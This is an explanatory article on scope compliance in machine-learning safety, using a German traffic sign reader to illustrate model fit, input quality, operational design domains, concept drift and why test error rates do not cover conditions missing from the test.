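# Scope compliance: prediction errors when a model is used outside the conditions it was designed for

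## A traffic sign reader and the three sources of its uncertainty

Scope compliance is a term from the safety engineering of machine learning. A model complies with its scope when it is used in the kind of situation its developers built and tested it for, and the error rate they measured applies only in such situations. Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, and Anna Maria Vollmer introduced the term in 2018. They grouped the reasons why a model's output may be wrong into three categories: model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Their running example is a model that reads German traffic signs from a car's camera images.

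Developers train such a model on examples instead of writing down what a stop sign looks like. They collect images, label each with the sign it shows, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. These images are the training data. A model could score well on them by memorising them, so the developers hold back other labelled images, the test set. The error rate is the share of test images the model gets wrong.

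Kläs and Vollmer took their 0.54% error rate from a real model. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported it for a model that averaged the answers of 25 neural networks. The combined model made 68 errors on the test set, about half as many as people made on the same images. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, has since recorded a network with an accuracy of 99.71%, an error rate of 0.29%.

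A car's software needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about the particular sign in front of the car. Kläs and Vollmer call this prediction uncertainty and define it as the likelihood that a model's output is wrong or, where the output is a number such as a distance, outside a stated range of accuracy. Because nobody can guarantee that a learned model will recognise every stop sign, they propose that the software around the model, which engineers can write as checkable rules, should handle the remaining uncertainty. If a reading is uncertain as the car nears a junction, the software could compare it with the car's GPS position, or slow the car to gain time for more images. Such rules need an estimate that changes with the situation, so a fixed error rate is not enough.

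### What the 0.54% is an average of

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. To make it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) drove on German roads in March, October and November 2010, recorded about ten hours of daytime video, and cut out 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign. Each physical sign contributed thirty images, taken as the car approached. They put all thirty in the same set, because training and test images of the same sign would not have been independent. The 12,630 images in the test set therefore show only about 420 physical signs.

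The model's 0.54% error rate is per image, and a passing car takes many images of each sign. The rate therefore doesn't directly show how many signs a car would ignore, although Kläs and Vollmer describe it as one stop sign in two hundred. A car can misread a few images and still get the sign right, or it can fail on the same sign repeatedly. A single right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond, caused more than 15% of all the model's errors. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the model misread about half the images of this sign, the ones in which overexposure had mostly washed out the yellow centre. The error rate also differed by kind of sign, at 0.93% on triangular danger signs and 0.07% on prohibitory signs other than speed limits.

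An experiment by Cireşan and colleagues gives an idea of how uneven the errors were. Their model attaches a confidence score to each answer. When they set aside the 1% of images with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.24%. From these figures one can work out the error rate among the images they set aside, which is about 30%:

0.54% ≈ (1% × 30%) + (99% × 0.24%)

The average therefore combines a large group of images on which the model almost never fails with a small group on which it fails about three times in ten. If an image taken in fog resembles the large group, its true error rate is about half of 0.54%, but if it resembles the small group, the rate is more than fifty times higher than 0.54%. We can't tell from the average which group it resembles, and the benchmark may contain too few foggy images to find out.

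The model's own confidence score picked out the bad images well, but the test images came from the same ten hours of video as the training images. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) gives two reasons for caution about such scores. First, scores that developers derive from the training data tend to be overconfident on new data. Second, training pushes a model to discard information that does not help it name the sign. Low resolution, for example, does not help it tell a 30 from an 80, but it is a good reason to doubt the answer. Error estimates also cannot be checked on a single image. To check an estimate of a 30% chance of error, one has to gather many images with that estimate and see whether the model misreads about 30% of them.

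### Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

Kläs and Vollmer identified three sources of uncertainty by following the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first define the scope, in this case recognizing traffic signs in all driving conditions for a passenger car on public roads in Germany. They then collect raw images, clean them, train the model on one part and test it on the other, and release it with its error rate. Problems can arise at each step and often go unnoticed at the next.

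*Model fit* concerns the training and testing of the model. A trained model only approximates the true relation between images and signs, because it has a limited number of adjustable parameters and learned from a limited number of examples. Kläs divides the resulting error into bias (the model is too simple to capture the relation), variance (the model depends too much on the particular examples it learned from) and irreducible error (which no model could remove). More data reduces variance, while a more complex model reduces bias but increases variance. The ordinary test error measures all three together. In the traffic sign example, model fit covers the mistakes that remain on clean, typical images, such as confusing two danger signs with similar icons.

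The 0.54% error rate mostly reflects model fit, but it also includes some errors caused by poor image quality. Kläs and Vollmer use it as an example of an error rate on cleaned data, but the German benchmark contains blurred, dark and overexposed images, and the yellow diamond looks washed out because of a fault in the picture. The error rate on good images alone would probably be lower.

The second source of uncertainty is *data quality*, which covers faults in the image. Later work by the same group, such as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), calls it input quality, a clearer name because it concerns the data the model receives in use. Examples are a low-resolution camera, a damaged lens, difficult light, rain and fog. The corresponding development activity is data preparation, in which developers commonly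 discard images that are very dark, blurred or shot against the sun. The cleaner they make the data, the less the test images resemble what a camera records on a wet evening. Input quality accounts for the additional uncertainty this difference causes.

To quantify this uncertainty, developers also have to test the model on degraded images, record how the error rate changes with each kind of fault, and then measure the same faults while the car is driving. Kläs points out that the worst conditions are rare in any representative collection and hard to photograph on purpose. Using software to add artificial fog and rain to existing images may help fill the gap. Long after the 2012 networks, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which proposes a broader benchmark, still lists motion blur, bad weather, low resolution and glare as a persistent challenge.

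*Scope compliance* depends on the first two steps, defining the scope and collecting raw data. Kläs and Vollmer distinguish two ways it can fail. The model may be used outside its intended scope, as when someone drives a car with a German sign reader to a country whose signs depart from the Vienna Convention, the treaty that standardises road signs across much of the world. The other failure can occur even if the car stays in Germany, when the developers' data do not represent conditions there. If they took their images only between May and October, the test set would probably contain no signs half covered by snow.

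The German benchmark illustrates the second kind of failure when compared with the scope in the example. "All driving conditions" includes night, but the benchmark's video was recorded in the daytime. Stallkamp and colleagues also started with 70 kinds of sign and kept 43, dropping those with too few usable examples. That was sensible for a competition, but a network with 43 possible answers will give one of them when it meets any of the other 27 kinds. The 0.54% error rate doesn't include such mistakes because none of those signs were in the test.

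### Why the sources form layers

Kläs and Vollmer draw the three sources as the layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, data quality around it and scope compliance outermost. The outer two layers correspond to two assumptions behind a test error, that the images in use are as good as the cleaned ones and that the test set properly represents the setting in which the model works. When the first assumption fails, input quality adds uncertainty to that from model fit, and when the second fails, scope compliance adds more. The uncertainty from model fit is therefore roughly a lower limit on the average uncertainty in real use, and improving the fit doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the other two sources. For example, the drop in error from 0.54% to 0.29% on German signs doesn't show how well the newer network would read signs in Ohio.

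Kläs and Vollmer would also use the layers to calculate uncertainty. As a first approximation, they would take the uncertainty from model fit, adjust it by a factor for the quality of the current image, and then account for the probability that the model is inside its scope. Gerber and colleagues go further, claiming that the onion model makes it possible to separate the three contributions mathematically.

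The border between the two outer layers is less sharp in practice than in the drawing. Kläs and Vollmer class snow on a sign under scope compliance because the summer data contain none, but it could also fairly be called poor input quality, since it hides part of the sign much as dirt on the lens does. It seems most workable to treat snow as a matter of scope compliance until developers have tested the model on snow-covered signs, because without those tests they have no error rate to adjust. Once they know the error rate, snow becomes a matter of input quality that the car can measure and allow for.

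### The older division into aleatoric and epistemic

Researchers in machine learning more often divide uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from randomness in the data that more data would not remove, and *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. Kläs and Vollmer chose not to use this division because they considered the boundary unclear, which makes it hard to use for rigorous measurement. They also wanted each class to correspond to something a developer can do.

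Fog destroys image detail that no amount of training can recover, which causes aleatoric uncertainty. It also causes epistemic uncertainty, because the model has seen few foggy images and would improve with more. Knowing that fog causes both kinds doesn't help a developer much. Uncertainty from model fit is also mixed, since its irreducible part is aleatoric while variance shrinks with more data. The aleatoric-epistemic distinction and the three sources divide uncertainty in different ways, and a person could use both without contradiction.

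Later theoretical work has made the complaint about the boundary look stronger than it may have in 2018. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division as researchers use it contains contradictions, and proposes a replacement. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives a case in which two accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two candidate models, and those two give definite but contradictory answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then as large as it can be if it is defined by disagreement between candidates, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain.

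This shows that the main rival to the three-source scheme has problems too, but it doesn't prove that the scheme is right. The scheme has also entered German standardisation. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a specification on uncertainty in machine learning (DIN SPEC 92005), has a figure of "sources and layers of uncertainty" in its main part and covers aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in an annex. This is not an independent endorsement, because Kläs was deputy chairman of the project, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*.

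### Driver assistance and the levels of automation

The consequences of misreading a sign depend on what the car does with the reading and on whether a person is watching. Driver assistance functions warn a driver or take over part of the driving while the person at the wheel remains the driver. Two of them often come up in crash investigations. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the American road-safety regulator, defines *adaptive cruise control* as adjusting the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and *automatic emergency braking* as applying the brakes when a forward collision is imminent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation, does not count emergency braking as driving automation because it acts only for a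 moment, whereas cruise control works continuously.

The standard runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system both steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver must supervise it at all times. A Level 3 system does all of the driving under certain conditions. The driver doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. SAE International assigns the level to the function that is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

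Level 2 reached private cars in the mid-2010s and Level 3 in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). The report found Level 4 only in limited services, such as robotaxis in some American cities. NHTSA advises buyers that no car on sale to consumers today has anything above Level 2.

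## What a model's scope is and how a model comes to be used outside it

Kläs and Vollmer described the scope of their traffic sign model as all driving conditions for a passenger car on public roads in Germany. That is enough to start collecting images, but too loose for an error rate, which is a share of a set of cases that the developers have to define. Kläs therefore defines a model's scope as a statistical population, the complete set of things about which a statistician wants to draw a conclusion. For an opinion poll, this might be everyone entitled to vote in Germany in a given year. For a model, it is the set of all objects or events that share certain properties, and it may be infinite.

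Statisticians usually bound a population in time, place and kind. Kläs does the same in his example, which covers valid traffic signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars, in 2016. "Valid" excludes signs that a road crew has crossed out with tape, "2016" excludes signs that Germany introduced later, and "passenger cars" excludes the higher view from a lorry's cab. The difference in viewpoint may affect accuracy, since *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a proposal for designing urban driving datasets, warns that perception software trained on passenger-car data may transfer poorly to other viewpoints.

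With these bounds set, developers can draw a sample of test images. If the sample represents the population, the error rate they measure holds for the whole population within a margin they can calculate, but they can't calculate such a margin for anything outside it.

A car can't always tell whether it is inside its model's scope. Near the Dutch border, its GPS position may be a few metres off, and a camera image may not show whether a sign is still valid. Scope compliance therefore has to be expressed as a probability. Of the two founding texts, Kläs and Vollmer's paper uses the probability that the model is outside its scope, while Kläs's later white paper uses the probability that it is inside. The probability of being outside is written p_out, so if the probability of being inside is 0.98, p_out is 0.02.

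The two texts also differ in that the paper refers to the scope for which developers *tested* the model, and the white paper to the scope they *intended*. If a model was tested only on summer images, a snow-covered sign in Bavaria is outside its scope by the paper's definition but inside it by the white paper's.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles have a similar concept, the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, or a requirement that certain road features be present. One SAE example is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a function for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no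 roadworks.

A driving function has a single ODD, which can include many variables, and the function works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The freeway function is outside its ODD on worn lane markings even if the weather and traffic are within limits. SAE International also warns against judging a function by its level of automation alone. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Only Levels 0 and 5 have no ODD limits.

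ISO (2023) published ISO 34503 to give manufacturers, authorities and insurers a common vocabulary for describing ODDs. The standard sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, lanes, junctions and signs), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Manufacturers can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, but they must state the boundaries objectively.

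ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the vehicle will run, and from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it at this moment. Suppose a city wants a driverless shuttle all year round, but the shuttle's ODD ends at light snowfall. The target domain extends beyond the ODD, so the shuttle needs additional safety measures for the snowy days. According to ISO, no ODD definition in practice covers everything that can occur in a target domain.

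The ODD is also entering regulation. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic.

An ODD usually applies to a whole driving system, whereas a scope in Kläs's sense applies to one model inside it. The vehicle's limits may therefore not match the limits of the model's data. An ODD that specifies daylight allows driving when a low sun is directly behind a sign, which can make the camera image darker than any in the training data. An ODD can also exclude conditions that the model could handle. SAE International notes that manufacturers may set an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or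 risk management. A manufacturer might keep its system off country roads even though the sign-reading model would work well there.

The two concepts have moved closer together in aviation, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the ODD to individual machine-learning components. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that locates the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft, a case where the stated ODD and the dataset differ considerably. The ODD requires the aircraft to be inside a cone-shaped approach path, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and at most 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on its slope and tilt. The runway must be marked and fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

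The dataset had 12,212 synthetic training images. Dario and colleagues checked them against the approach path and found that only 7,868, about 64%, were inside the ODD. Before training, they removed the other 4,344, which came from conditions the model was not meant to work in. They could not check the weather requirement the same way because the dataset's records contain no weather information.

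### What developers intend, write down, sample and achieve

Much of the confusion about scope comes from using the word for four different sets of conditions. The *intended scope* is what the developers want the model to cover, for example every sign a driver meets on German roads. The *written scope* is what they put in the specification, which may leave open cases that nobody thought about. For example, "public roads in Germany" doesn't specify whether the electronic signs above a motorway count.

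The *sampled conditions* are those in the training and test data. *Towards Safer Cities* calls them the "recorded ODD" of a dataset, as distinct from a vehicle's ODD. The recorded ODD includes everything the sensors capture during a recording, planned or not. Some of these conditions are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and information from outside services may be less accurate than data taken from the recording.

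Finally, the *handled conditions* are the inputs for which the model gives the right answer. Dario and colleagues describe this set as purely theoretical, because finding its exact boundary would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. Developers can only estimate parts of it by testing.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw these sets as regions on a map. The ODD is an area within the whole world of possible inputs. The region the model has learned covers most of the ODD, but leaves some of it out and has holes. They place three traffic signs on the map:

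- A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it because few training images show it.
- Another European sign falls in a hole. The developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model failed to learn this particular sign.

The three errors look the same to the driver but call for different remedies. More images would help with the rare sign, and different training settings would help with the sign in the hole. For the Chinese sign, the manufacturer has to either keep the car out of China or extend the model's scope and collect data there. Scope compliance covers the error on the Chinese sign and, if the test set doesn't include the rare sign, the error on that sign too. The error on the sign in the hole is a problem of model fit.

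### Use outside the intended scope

The most direct way to create a mismatch is to use a model in a place its developers did not intend. Kläs's example is a model tested on German signs and used on roads in the United States. An American speed limit sign is a white rectangle with the words "speed limit" above the number, while the German one is a round sign with a red ring. American warning signs are yellow diamonds, and so is the German right-of-way sign. The model can output only German sign types, so it will make errors even on sharp images. If it classified a warning sign as a right-of-way sign, the car's software might infer that crossing traffic has to give way.

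The model would still get some signs right, since the two countries' stop signs look much alike, but nobody has measured its error rate there.

The developers may have done careful work in such a case, but a driver crosses a border, a manufacturer sells the function in a new market without new tests, or an operator fits it to a different kind of vehicle. ISO also asks developers to test systems in scenarios outside the ODD, to make sure that people can't misuse them there. The car can often detect this kind of mismatch by comparing its location or the date with the written scope.

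### Data that do not represent the scope

Comparing the car's location with a written scope doesn't help when the data is missing conditions that the scope includes. Kläs and Vollmer's summer images contain no snow-covered signs, but a driver in Munich who meets such signs in January is using the model exactly as the manufacturer intended.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties that data need to cover an ODD under EASA's objectives. The data are *complete* if they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and *representative* if those conditions occur in the prescribed proportions. Completeness alone is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, five kinds of weather, four levels of light and six types of road make 120 combinations. The paper finds that no comprehensive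 process yet exists for meeting both requirements together.

The summer images are incomplete. Adding ten images of snow would fill the most obvious gap, but if snow covers 3% of the signs that drivers meet, ten images in a test set of 12,000 still give it far too little weight. Developers who collect many images of rare conditions to measure performance in them create the opposite problem. Their data become more complete but less representative, so the plain average over the test set no longer estimates the error rate in use.

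A calculation in Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how large this effect can be. A customer has been promised that a system for telling dogs from cats in Germany will be right 90% of the time. In fact it recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers check it with 1,000 images each. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, and the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. One would accept the system and the other would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is

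(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%

Every image in both tests was inside the scope, and both testers measured correctly. Either could have calculated 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is. To do the same for traffic signs, developers need to know how often each condition occurs in the scope, which a list of permitted conditions doesn't show.

### Concept drift

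Data that were representative when collected can stop being so. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Kläs treats it as a special kind of scope compliance failure. He considers it unavoidable in the long run for almost any model whose subject is not governed purely by stable physical laws, because a test set can only contain data from the past.

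Probability notation helps to distinguish drift from the missing snow example. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) describes which answer is correct for a given input. Hodge and colleagues use *covariate shift* to mean that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime images runs at night, because the images change but a stop sign still means stop. With concept drift, p(y|x) changes, so an answer that was right for an image last year may be wrong for the same image today.

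Kläs gives the example of 2017, when Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs. A model trained on the 2016 signs has no correct answer for a new one, and it may correctly recognise a withdrawn sign but report a rule that no longer applies. Only some of these cases are drift in the strict sense, because a new sign introduces images and answers without changing how existing images relate to their answers. Either way, the error rate the developers measured in 2016 no longer applies to the signs on the road.

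Drift also makes it hard to set a time limit for a scope. Kläs's example population ends with 2016, so taken literally it excludes every use of the model from 1 January 2017, even on stop signs that had not changed. If the developers leave out the year, the model stays within its stated scope while its measured error rate goes out of date. Regular reviews seem a reasonable compromise, in which the developers test the model on new images and retrain it if the error rate has risen.

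### Whether fog is a matter of quality or of scope

Kläs and Vollmer treat fog as a matter of input quality. That is correct in their example, because "all driving conditions" includes fog, so a foggy image is a poor image within the scope. The runway model's ODD explicitly excludes fog, so a foggy approach is a failure of scope compliance for that model. Fog may affect the camera in the same way in both cases, which differ only in whether the developers undertook to cover it.

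A written scope can also limit how dense the fog may be. Hodge and colleagues list fog or rain heavier than the maximum that developers anticipated among the causes of shift. If the scope requires a visibility of at least 100 metres, fog with a visibility of 50 metres is a scope problem. Fog with a visibility of 150 metres is an input-quality problem, but, as with snow, only once the developers have tested the model in fog of that density.

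This lets developers improve their figures without improving the model. If they remove fog from the scope, they no longer have to count errors in fog, and the published error rate falls. But if 2% of all driving takes place in fog and the system stays on, that 2% is now part of p_out, and the driver's risk is unchanged. To interpret an error rate, readers therefore need to know the scope it applies to and have an estimate of how often real use falls outside that scope.

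A model can still give mostly correct answers outside its scope. Dario and colleagues trained their runway model on clear images, and its operational design domain (ODD) excluded fog. They then tested it on both unaltered images and images degraded with software. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or marked something else. The error rate was 20% on the unaltered images, 29% in the heaviest artificial fog and 82% with the heaviest random image noise.

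They nevertheless treated the foggy images as unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. Their automatic ODD check used only the aircraft's position and orientation, which the added fog did not change. In practice, whether an input is classed as inside the ODD can depend on which limits the system can measure.

### Unfamiliar input inside the scope and familiar input outside it

Machine-learning researchers more often ask whether an input is *out-of-distribution*, that is, unlike the data on which the model was trained. This overlaps with being out of scope, but whether a situation is in scope depends on what the developers intended rather than on the training data.

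Authors define terms such as "in-distribution" differently. Dario and colleagues call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses "in-ODD" for inputs consistent with the model's defined input space and "in-distribution" for inputs consistent with its intended function. It is therefore worth checking whether each paper compares inputs with a specification or with data.

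For a model trained on German signs in summer, the two distinctions give four cases.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the scope** | A clean German stop sign in daylight | A German stop sign half covered by snow |
| **Outside the scope** | A British "50" speed limit sign | An American "speed limit 50" sign |

The published error rate applies to the clean German stop sign. The model can still get it wrong, and Dario and colleagues point out that models fail on some inputs that closely resemble their training data. The snow-covered sign is unfamiliar even though the car is where it should be, so checking the car's location would find nothing wrong, but comparing the image with the training images might reveal a problem. Both checks could raise an alarm for the American sign.

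The British sign is the hardest case. It is a white disc with a red ring and the number 50, much like its German counterpart, and the model correctly outputs "50" with high confidence. But British limits are in miles per hour, and 50 miles per hour is about 80 kilometres per hour. If the car's software treats the number as kilometres per hour, as in Germany, the car slows to about 31 miles per hour on a road where other traffic may be doing 50. Conversely, a car set up for British signs would treat a German "50" as a limit of about 80 kilometres per hour.

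Whether the model has made an error depends on how the developers defined its output. If the output is the number on the sign, "50" is correct and the mistake is in the software that adds the unit. If it is a speed limit in kilometres per hour, "50" is wrong. Either way, the model is being used outside its scope, because the scope is German signs and the rule for turning the number into a speed holds only for those signs. A use can therefore be out of scope even when the model's answer is right.

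In concept drift notation, the image x is practically the same in both countries but the correct answer y differs, so p(y|x) changes with place instead of time. The image alone cannot show which country's rules apply, so the car needs other information, such as its position.

### The objection that the boundaries are not sharp

All of this assumes that a situation is either inside a scope or outside it, but many real conditions change gradually. Rain, for example, doesn't become heavy at a particular moment. SAE International's standard partly supports this objection. It describes a Level 3 motorway function whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system can keep going by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and SAE International doesn't necessarily count this as leaving the ODD. When the lines disappear for longer, the system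 asks the person at the wheel to take over, but the standard lets the system determine how long is too long.

Developers can state the conditions a model is meant for even when they can't fully specify its task. Dario and colleagues raise the difficulty that developers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the task, so asking them to specify fully where the model works may seem unreasonable. However, people can write down countries, dates, speeds and amounts of rainfall even for a task like recognizing stop signs, where nobody could list every arrangement of pixels that shows one. Dario and colleagues consider it possible to state operating conditions in terms of variables such as position, speed and weather. Translating these conditions into limits on the images is much harder.

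How much a blurred boundary matters depends on how quickly errors increase across it. If a sign reader's scope ends at 100 metres of visibility, it probably performs about equally well at 99 and 101 metres, so a somewhat arbitrary cutoff does little harm as long as little of the driving happens near it. At a national border, the correct answers can change from one metre to the next, but that boundary is sharp. Blurred boundaries matter most for conditions that worsen gradually and that the car often drives in, such as moderate rain. Developers would do better to measure the error rate at several intensities of rain than to argue about where rain becomes heavy.

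### Deriving an ODD from data and giving it probabilities

Another response is to make the boundary itself gradual. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this for cases in which experts can't write a complete ODD in advance. They start from recorded operating conditions, each described by numbers such as altitude and speed. Around every recorded point they place a bell-shaped function with the value 1 at the point itself, falling towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the N recorded points give N values α₁(x) to α_N(x), which combine into a single *affinity*:

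α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are close enough to matter, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share, for example 10%, of the recorded conditions they held back. If they also have examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, they narrow the nearby bell curves until the affinity at those points is very low.

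The affinity falls gradually, so a system could issue a warning before the affinity crosses the threshold. But the affinity is a degree of membership, so a value of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being inside the scope, and subtracting it from 1 does not give p_out.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They already knew each component's true ODD. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But with the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, the method identified only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD, and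 the method classifies conditions missing from the recordings as outside. The 10% rate holds only when conditions occur as often as they did in the recordings.

This caution is mostly welcome for safety, but it also shows that the method recovers the sampled conditions, not the intended scope. If it were applied to sign images from May to October, it would presumably place snow outside the ODD. That would be useful to know, but the driver in Munich would still expect the function to work in January. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so it includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that don't. They intend the method to support expert judgement, not replace it.

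Wiesbrock starts from the experts' description and adds the frequencies that an ordinary ODD lacks. The description is an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. It divides all possible situations into classes, and each class has a probability. If 3/7 of the animals in the dog and cat example are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. Testers then draw test cases according to these probabilities instead of covering every combination equally.

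A real ODD has far too many combinations of properties for anyone to assign each one a probability by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks experts only how often each property occurs overall and how the properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the rest. His main example is an automatic train that must detect obstacles. Railway lines in the model consist of segments of different length and curvature, with more curves on regional lines than on high-speed ones. The model also includes signals, weather, road crossings and other traffic.

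Ideally, developers would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail in any two situations in the same class. For traffic signs, they would split "fog" by density, and perhaps again by time of day, as long as the error rate differed between the parts. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that even a rough model of the frequencies is better than none. Such a model would bring an ODD closer to what Kläs means by a statistical population, because it describes both which situations belong to the scope and how often each occurs.

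## Why a test score does not cover conditions missing from the test

Knowing how often a sign reader meets snow doesn't tell developers how often it misreads a snow-covered sign. It is tempting to infer that from a good test score, on the grounds that a model this accurate in summer can hardly be bad in winter. The argument against this inference has three premises:

1. A test score estimates the model's average error under the conditions that the developers sampled.
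2. The developers did not sample conditions outside the scope.
3. Two models can have the same test score and very different error rates in conditions that the test leaves out.

If these are true, the test score sets no limit on the error rate outside the scope.

Because of how sampling works, a test score covers only the conditions that were sampled. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls this a narrow guarantee, because a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

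"Scope" can mean either the tested conditions or the intended conditions. By definition, developers have sampled nothing outside the tested conditions, and the argument also applies to any intended conditions that the test left out, such as snow. In the calculations that follow, p_out is therefore the share of use in any condition missing from the test.

Two models can get the same test score and still perform very differently in conditions the test leaves out. Suppose we copy a model that reads road signs and add a rule that makes the copy answer "stop" whenever snow covers part of a sign. On a test set of summer images, the rule never applies, so both models give the same answers and have the same error rate. In January, the original may read most snowy signs correctly, while the copy gets nearly all of them wrong. Nobody would add such a rule in practice, so experiments are needed to find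 out whether ordinary training produces sensible models.

### Splitting the total error

Let e_in be the error rate inside the tested conditions and e_out the error rate outside them. The error rate over all use is

total error = e_in × (1 − p_out) + e_out × p_out

Suppose a car's sign reader has an error rate of 0.54% in the conditions it was designed for and spends 5% of its use outside them. Errors inside those conditions add 0.54% × 0.95, or about 0.51%, to the total error rate. Errors outside them add anywhere from 0% (if the model is always right there) to 5% (if it is always wrong), so the total is between about 0.51% and 5.51%. A test that covers only the design conditions cannot show where in this range the total lies.

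The error rate outside the test conditions could be near either end of the range. In the United States, the German sign reader may get nearly every stop sign right and every yellow warning sign wrong. If 10% of readings outside the test conditions are wrong, the total error rate is about 1.01%, nearly twice the published figure, and the 5% of driving outside the test conditions causes about half of all errors.

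An older theoretical result gives almost the same range. Miller and colleagues cite a bound under which a model's accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most a measure of the distance between them. One such measure, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If 5% of use is in conditions that never occur in the test, the distance between test and use is 0.05, so the total error can exceed the test error by at most 5 percentage points. But the distance between the test and the outside conditions alone is 1, so the bound does not limit the error rate in those conditions.

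Collecting more images of the same kind helps only with the inside term. The 0.54% comes from 68 errors in 12,630 images. If those images were independent, the usual 95% margin would be about 0.13 percentage points either way, and the total error would be between 0.39% and 5.63%. A test set a hundred times larger would shrink the margin to about 0.013 points and the range to between 0.50% and 5.53%. Almost all of the remaining width comes from the outside term, which more daytime images don't affect. (The real margin is wider than 0.13 points because the benchmark shows each sign thirty times.)

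### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary training produces models that score alike on a test but behave differently in other conditions. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

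D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair gives a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second about 4.5%. The paper shows two fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

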